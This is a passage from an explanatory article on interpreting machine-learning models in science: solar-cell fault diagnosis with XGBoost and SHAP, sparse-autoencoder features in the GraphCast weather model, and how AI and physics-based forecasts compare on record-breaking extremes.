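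The same paper shows how easily a comparison of model types can mislead. In a separate task, the team trained models to predict efficiency from six design parameters, using a regular grid with four values of each parameter. XGBoost explained 99.97 per cent of the variance at held-out grid points but only 58 per cent for cells between grid points. An ordinary network explained 99.8 and 99.4 per cent. XGBoost's decision trees predict in steps, and the grid data could not determine where between two values a step should fall. Training on 3,000 cells spread through the whole range raised XGBoost's score to 99.5 per cent.

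### What the physical features save a network from learning

If the five temperatures are evenly spaced, the activation energy is a weighted sum of the five voltages:

3.0 V₃₀₀ + 1.6 V₃₂₅ + 0.2 V₃₅₀ − 1.2 V₃₇₅ − 2.6 V₄₀₀.

A single neuron could compute this feature, but training would have to find large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel, from voltages that mostly rise and fall together. With unlimited examples, training would find them, but with 2,000, many other weightings fit almost as well. Supplying the feature removes the need to choose among them. A decision tree compares one input with one threshold at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the sum. That may be why trees lose more accuracy than the ordinary network when the features are missing.

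Similarly, fitting a soliton builds in the steps of ignoring the cloud's overall shape, finding the dip and comparing its two halves. A convolutional network has to learn these steps from a few thousand pictures.

The weighted sum also amplifies measurement error, turning an independent error of 3 mV in each voltage into an error of about 13 mV in the activation energy. When Sarker and Imtiaz added realistic measurement noise to the test cells, XGBoost's score fell from 0.938 to 0.609, below that of the hand-written rules. Training with noise raised it to about 0.84. The comparison between physical and raw inputs used clean curves, so it does not show which inputs would do better on noisy ones.

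### Checking attributions in the simulator

Interpreting XGBoost requires an attribution method, and the team used SHAP. They also had a simulator, so they could change one fault at a time and see which features changed. The ocean studies had no such test. The team compared each feature's change with its normal spread in the training data.

For four of the six faults, the feature that SHAP ranked highest responded clearly when the fault was made worse. Worsening the back contact, for example, changed the straightness of the voltage curve by 6.1 standard deviations. For the two interface faults, the top-ranked feature changed by only 0.2 standard deviations, so the model was probably relying on chance correlations or on weak effects of the fault spread over several features. Adding a different kind of measurement would help with these faults more than changing the model.

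### More data and different cells

In the learning curves, the feature-based model beat the convolutional network at every training size up to 1,992 cells, and the gap showed no sign of closing. But the two models differ in both input and type, and 1,992 cells is a small dataset. Each cell takes nine simulations of about 1.5 seconds each, so 20,000 cells would need roughly three days on one copy of the simulator. The team could have extended the test, and they accept that a much larger dataset or another architecture might close the gap.

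There are no learning curves for the solitons. Spielman and Zwolak expect convolutional networks to improve with many more labelled images, especially of the rare types. But if the labels still came from the fits, a network could at best match the rules.

Physical features also do not guarantee robustness. The solar-cell training data contained all 15 pairs of faults, and XGBoost named the exact faults in 54 per cent of cells with a pair. When the team removed one pair at a time from the training data, that figure fell to 2 per cent for cells with the missing pair, and the model usually found only the fault with the stronger electrical effect. A change in absorber thickness did much less harm. A model trained on thin absorbers scored 0.913 on thick ones, and one trained on thick absorbers scored 0.879 on thin ones.

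In a harder test, the team applied a version of the model to published measurements of two real cells made from a different tin perovskite. It gave bulk defects scores of 0.99 and 0.96, in line with the original researchers' explanation, but it also gave defects at one interface scores of 0.90 and 0.95. This test cannot establish the model's accuracy, because it covers only two cells and has no confirmed diagnosis. Only one of the two cells had been treated to reduce the number of defects. Estimates of the reduction, for this pair and for a second untreated and treated pair, missed the published ratios by factors of 18 and 5, although the published figures measure somewhat different quantities.

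## GraphCast, a weather model traced after training

In the solar-cell study, the most accurate model used 15 physical features that the team had computed before training. Researchers can instead train a network on all the available data and then look inside it for quantities they recognise. They have tried this on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. All of its inputs have physical names, but there are far too many to follow.

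### Half a billion named inputs

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the weather at one moment with 227 quantities at each point of a global grid. The five surface quantities are temperature, two components of wind, sea-level pressure and rainfall. The other 222 are temperature, specific humidity, three components of wind and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface), each at 37 atmospheric levels. The grid has 721 × 1,440 points, about 28 km apart at the equator, so one weather state has 235,680,480 values.

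GraphCast takes the current state and the state six hours earlier, along with incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, latitude, longitude and a few other known quantities. This makes 474 inputs per point, or about 492 million in total. The network predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast.

Knowing what specific humidity at 700 hPa means doesn't help a meteorologist much when there are a million values of it. The ocean network had only eight inputs. For GraphCast, an attribution method would have to return 474 global maps to explain one predicted number, and GraphCast predicts 235 million numbers at each step.

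Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise squared error on 1979 to 2017 data from ERA5, the record of past weather also used to test the cloud equation. They compared it with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and then the most accurate single forecast in operation. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere. GraphCast took under a minute on one chip, while HRES took about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 cores.

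GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours hedging between possible outcomes, so its forecasts become blurrier further ahead. To check whether this explained its lead, the team blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that most improved their accuracy. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0 per cent of the combinations.

AI models have since entered routine use. ECMWF has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that AI models now often beat physics-based ones on overall scores, and that the newer ones produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Most AI models still depend on a physics-based system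 to turn observations into a starting state.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

GraphCast first transfers its inputs to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread over the globe. Each node holds 512 numbers. Sixteen layers update these numbers using information from linked nodes, and the network then converts the result back to the grid. The 512 numbers are unlabelled, and in networks of this kind a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

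MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, borrowed a tool from research on language models to re-express these numbers. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each node's state is roughly a sum of a few "features" from a long list, where a feature is a fixed direction in the space of 512 numbers. If v is the state of one node, the autoencoder computes

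a = TopK(W_enc (v − b)),

v̂ = W_dec a + b.

The matrix W_enc gives v a score for each of 4,096 features. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores, called activations, and sets the rest to zero. W_dec multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction v̂. Training finds the two matrices and the offset b by minimising

loss = E(v, v̂) + (1/32) E(v − v̂, ṽ),

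where E is the mean squared difference. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second exists because some features never reach the top 32 and so never learn anything. The autoencoder has to predict what the reconstruction missed, v − v̂, using only features that have been inactive for the last 5 million examples. That prediction is ṽ. Nothing in the loss refers to the weather, so any match between a feature and a storm is something the researchers have to find afterwards.

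Here is an invented example with a state of two numbers, v = (3.1, 3.9), three features and an offset of zero.

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Desert heat | (1, 0) | 3.10 |
| Rain | (0, 1) | 3.90 |
| Cyclone | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 |

If TopK keeps one feature, it keeps the cyclone feature, and the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.99, 3.98). Both numbers are needed to identify the cyclone, because the first alone could have meant desert heat.

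### Features that resemble weather

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather and recorded the states at layer 8, which gave 2.39 billion examples. Some features of the autoencoder trained on them follow the heating of deserts, the tropical rain belt or rainforests in daylight. Two follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the network must infer it, but they acknowledge that they show only a correlation. A simpler possibility is that these two features depend only on latitude and time of year, which are both inputs. Such features would also grow and shrink with the ice every year. Comparing the features with the ice in years when its extent was unusual would help to distinguish the two explanations.

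Other features clearly have nothing to do with weather. Some follow the structure of GraphCast's mesh, in which certain nodes have more and longer links than others. An autoencoder trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also found features with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data have those cycles. But those features mostly marked particular regions, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather.

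MacMillan and Ouellette used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They fitted a separate classifier to each feature to predict from its activation alone whether a node lay inside a cyclone. They scored the classifiers by F1, as in the solar-cell study. The best feature (number 3243) reached 0.48, while the best of the 512 original numbers reached 0.01. Nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but a classifier with that score could still miss about half of the cyclone nodes and be wrong about half of the nodes it flags.

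### Strengthening a hurricane from inside the network

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether feature 3243 affects the forecast by changing its activation. They ran seven ten-day GraphCast forecasts starting from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. At layer 8 of every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5, and left the other features unchanged. They also added back v − v̂, the part of the state that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct, so that its errors would not disturb the forecast.

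Larger values of γ produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the centre of the storm. Ida kept roughly the same path and weakened over land, except when γ was 0.5, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked the altered storms against physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure force towards the centre roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

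g ∂Z/∂r = u²/r + f u,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, u the speed of the wind around it and f the Coriolis parameter. At 27° north and 50 km from the eye, a wind of 50 m/s needs a pressure force of 0.053 m/s². A wind of 55 m/s needs 0.064, so 10 per cent more wind takes 20 per cent more force. The altered storms kept this relation for moderate values of γ. If the feature had controlled the wind alone, the two sides would no longer have matched.

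This is stronger evidence than an attribution or a correlation, because changing the feature changed the storm. It's less clear that the feature itself contains the physics of a hurricane. The eight layers that follow layer 8 may have restored the balance after the disturbance, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette leave to future research. They also don't report altering other features by the same amounts, which would show how specific the effect is to this one.

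### Different autoencoders, different features

Autoencoders start training from random weights, so two of them may learn different features from the same states. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 80 autoencoders, five at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They compared the features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 times in 2018 and 2019, and scored three properties. The last column gives the median scores of the feature in their main layer-8 autoencoder that best matched cyclone positions.

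| Property | Score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Position | F1 between the nodes where the feature is active and the area of gale-force wind | 0.512 |
| Pressure pattern | Rank correlation between activation and how far pressure is below normal | 0.644 |
| Intensity | Highest activation minus deepest pressure drop, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.180 |

For intensity, 0 would be a perfect match. The scores change a lot during a storm's life, which the medians don't show. When Hurricane Dorian was at full strength on 1 September 2019, the feature's F1 for position was 0.846, but it was low while the storm was forming and again near the end.

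The individual features were not very stable across the five layer-8 autoencoders. The best F1 for position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, with the main autoencoder scoring highest. Its second-best feature scored 0.203, while in another autoencoder the top two were only 0.027 apart. In one of the five, the best feature for position was not the best for the pressure pattern. A "cyclone feature" found with a single autoencoder therefore reflects both GraphCast and that autoencoder's training run.

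Liu and colleagues argue that the overall organisation is stable even though the features are not. They say that several features relate to each property, and a smaller group relates to both position and pressure pattern. They measure how many features relate to a property with an effective number of features, 1/Σp², where p is each feature's share of the total score. For example, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective number of 1.9. In the main autoencoder, the effective number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity.

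The figure for intensity is probably too high, because a feature that reached the same activation in every storm could still score well if that activation matched a typical storm. The claim of stability is also only roughly true, since the effective number for pressure pattern among the top four features ranged from 1.16 to 2.88 across the five autoencoders, on a scale from 1 to 4.

The results across layers are more convincing. At every layer, the best feature for position also had a positive correlation with the pressure pattern. Up to layer 7, these features matched the cyclone's current position at least as well as its position six hours later, and from layer 8 onwards they matched the later position better. The match with the pressure pattern made the same switch one layer later. These shifts would be expected if the features reflect the forecast as it takes shape. Liu and colleagues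 caution that a match does not show that GraphCast uses a feature. Showing that takes an experiment like the one on Ida.

Results for other kinds of weather are mixed. Atmospheric rivers are narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain on the American west coast. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow them, but one of the 512 original numbers, with an F1 of 0.30, did nearly as well, perhaps because these rivers are closely tied to water vapour. Liu and colleagues report that Mathai and others, in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (2026), found features that track the rivers' intensity and persist through the layers. MacMillan and Ouellette found no good match for blocking, in which a stationary weather system diverts others around it, and the best F1 was 0.1.

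### Compared with choosing the inputs in advance

The main advantage of this method is that it does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network and its inputs unchanged. It can also reveal quantities that no one thought to supply as inputs. But in practice, researchers have recognised features by matching them to phenomena they already knew, and features without a match remain unexplained.

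The explanation is also much less complete than for the landslide network, where a few credits add up exactly to the score. In GraphCast, 32 features are active at each of 40,962 nodes, or 1.3 million activations for one layer of one six-hour step, and most of the 4,096 features have no agreed meaning. The autoencoder does not fully reconstruct each state, and it leaves out the numbers that GraphCast stores on the 327,660 links between nodes. Nobody can yet trace a forecast of Ida from the inputs through the cyclone feature to the predicted wind.

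The features also depend on the settings researchers choose, including how many features to list. Lists of 2,048 or 4,096 features gave the best matches for cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that longer lists split cyclones into separate features for different oceans. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) presents software for exploring such models' internal states and notes that researchers have not yet applied these methods extensively to AI weather models.

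### Weather beyond the historical record

GraphCast's scores from 2022 mostly measure its performance in ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two similar AI models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on conditions more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 for those years. Any value beyond these limits in 2020 counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

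Over the whole of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On the records, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts for the next few days. The year 2018 gave the same pattern. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a temperature went past the old record, the more they underestimated the extreme, as if something capped their forecasts near the old value. (The team published the errors as graphs, without listing the values.)

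Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models cannot extrapolate, whereas the equations in HRES still hold in unfamiliar conditions. That fits what happened to the convection networks under warming, but it may not be the whole explanation. They also tested an operational version of GraphCast, which DeepMind had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021. This version still did worse than HRES on the records, even though those data include the test year. Autoencoders might help explain why, for example by showing whether a heat feature stops rising once the temperature passes the old record, but neither cyclone study looked at this.

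Wessel and colleagues blame the comparison instead. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one of them. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and there is a 10 per cent chance of 42 °C and a 90 per cent chance of 38 °C. The average is 38.4 °C, so a model that forecasts the average never forecasts a record. A forecast that picks one outcome at random, according to these chances, predicts a record 10 per cent of the time, which is as often as records occur.

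This explains why GraphCast forecasts too few records, but not why its errors on them are larger than HRES's. On days that reach 42 °C, the average is 3.6 degrees too low. The random pick is too low by the same amount on average, and its root-mean-square error is slightly larger, at 3.8 degrees. HRES must therefore have some other advantage on records, such as better information or a tendency to forecast higher temperatures. This fits Wessel and colleagues' finding that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts in more than 80 per cent of record cases, since a randomly chosen member of the set would be above it about half the time.

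Their direct test is more persuasive. They compared ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts with those of two AI models that each produce more than 50 at a time, using temperatures over land in 2022. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if not). The table shows how much each system improved this score three days ahead.

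| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |

With a simple correction fitted to past errors, the physics-based system misses fewer records, but the AI models still give better probabilities.

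These results come from checking the forecasts against ECMWF's starting states. The results are mixed when the forecasts are checked against ERA5, and the physics-based system then gives better probabilities for records at midnight UTC. The two datasets often differ on which cases count as records. ERA5 has 622,799 for 2022 and the starting states have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models' Brier scores for records were 7 to 19 per cent better when the forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

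Wessel and colleagues tested only heat in a single year, so their study does not challenge the findings on cold and wind. They also don't rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating. Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (June 2026) that Zhang's team had begun testing models that produce many forecasts and suspected these models would have similar limits.
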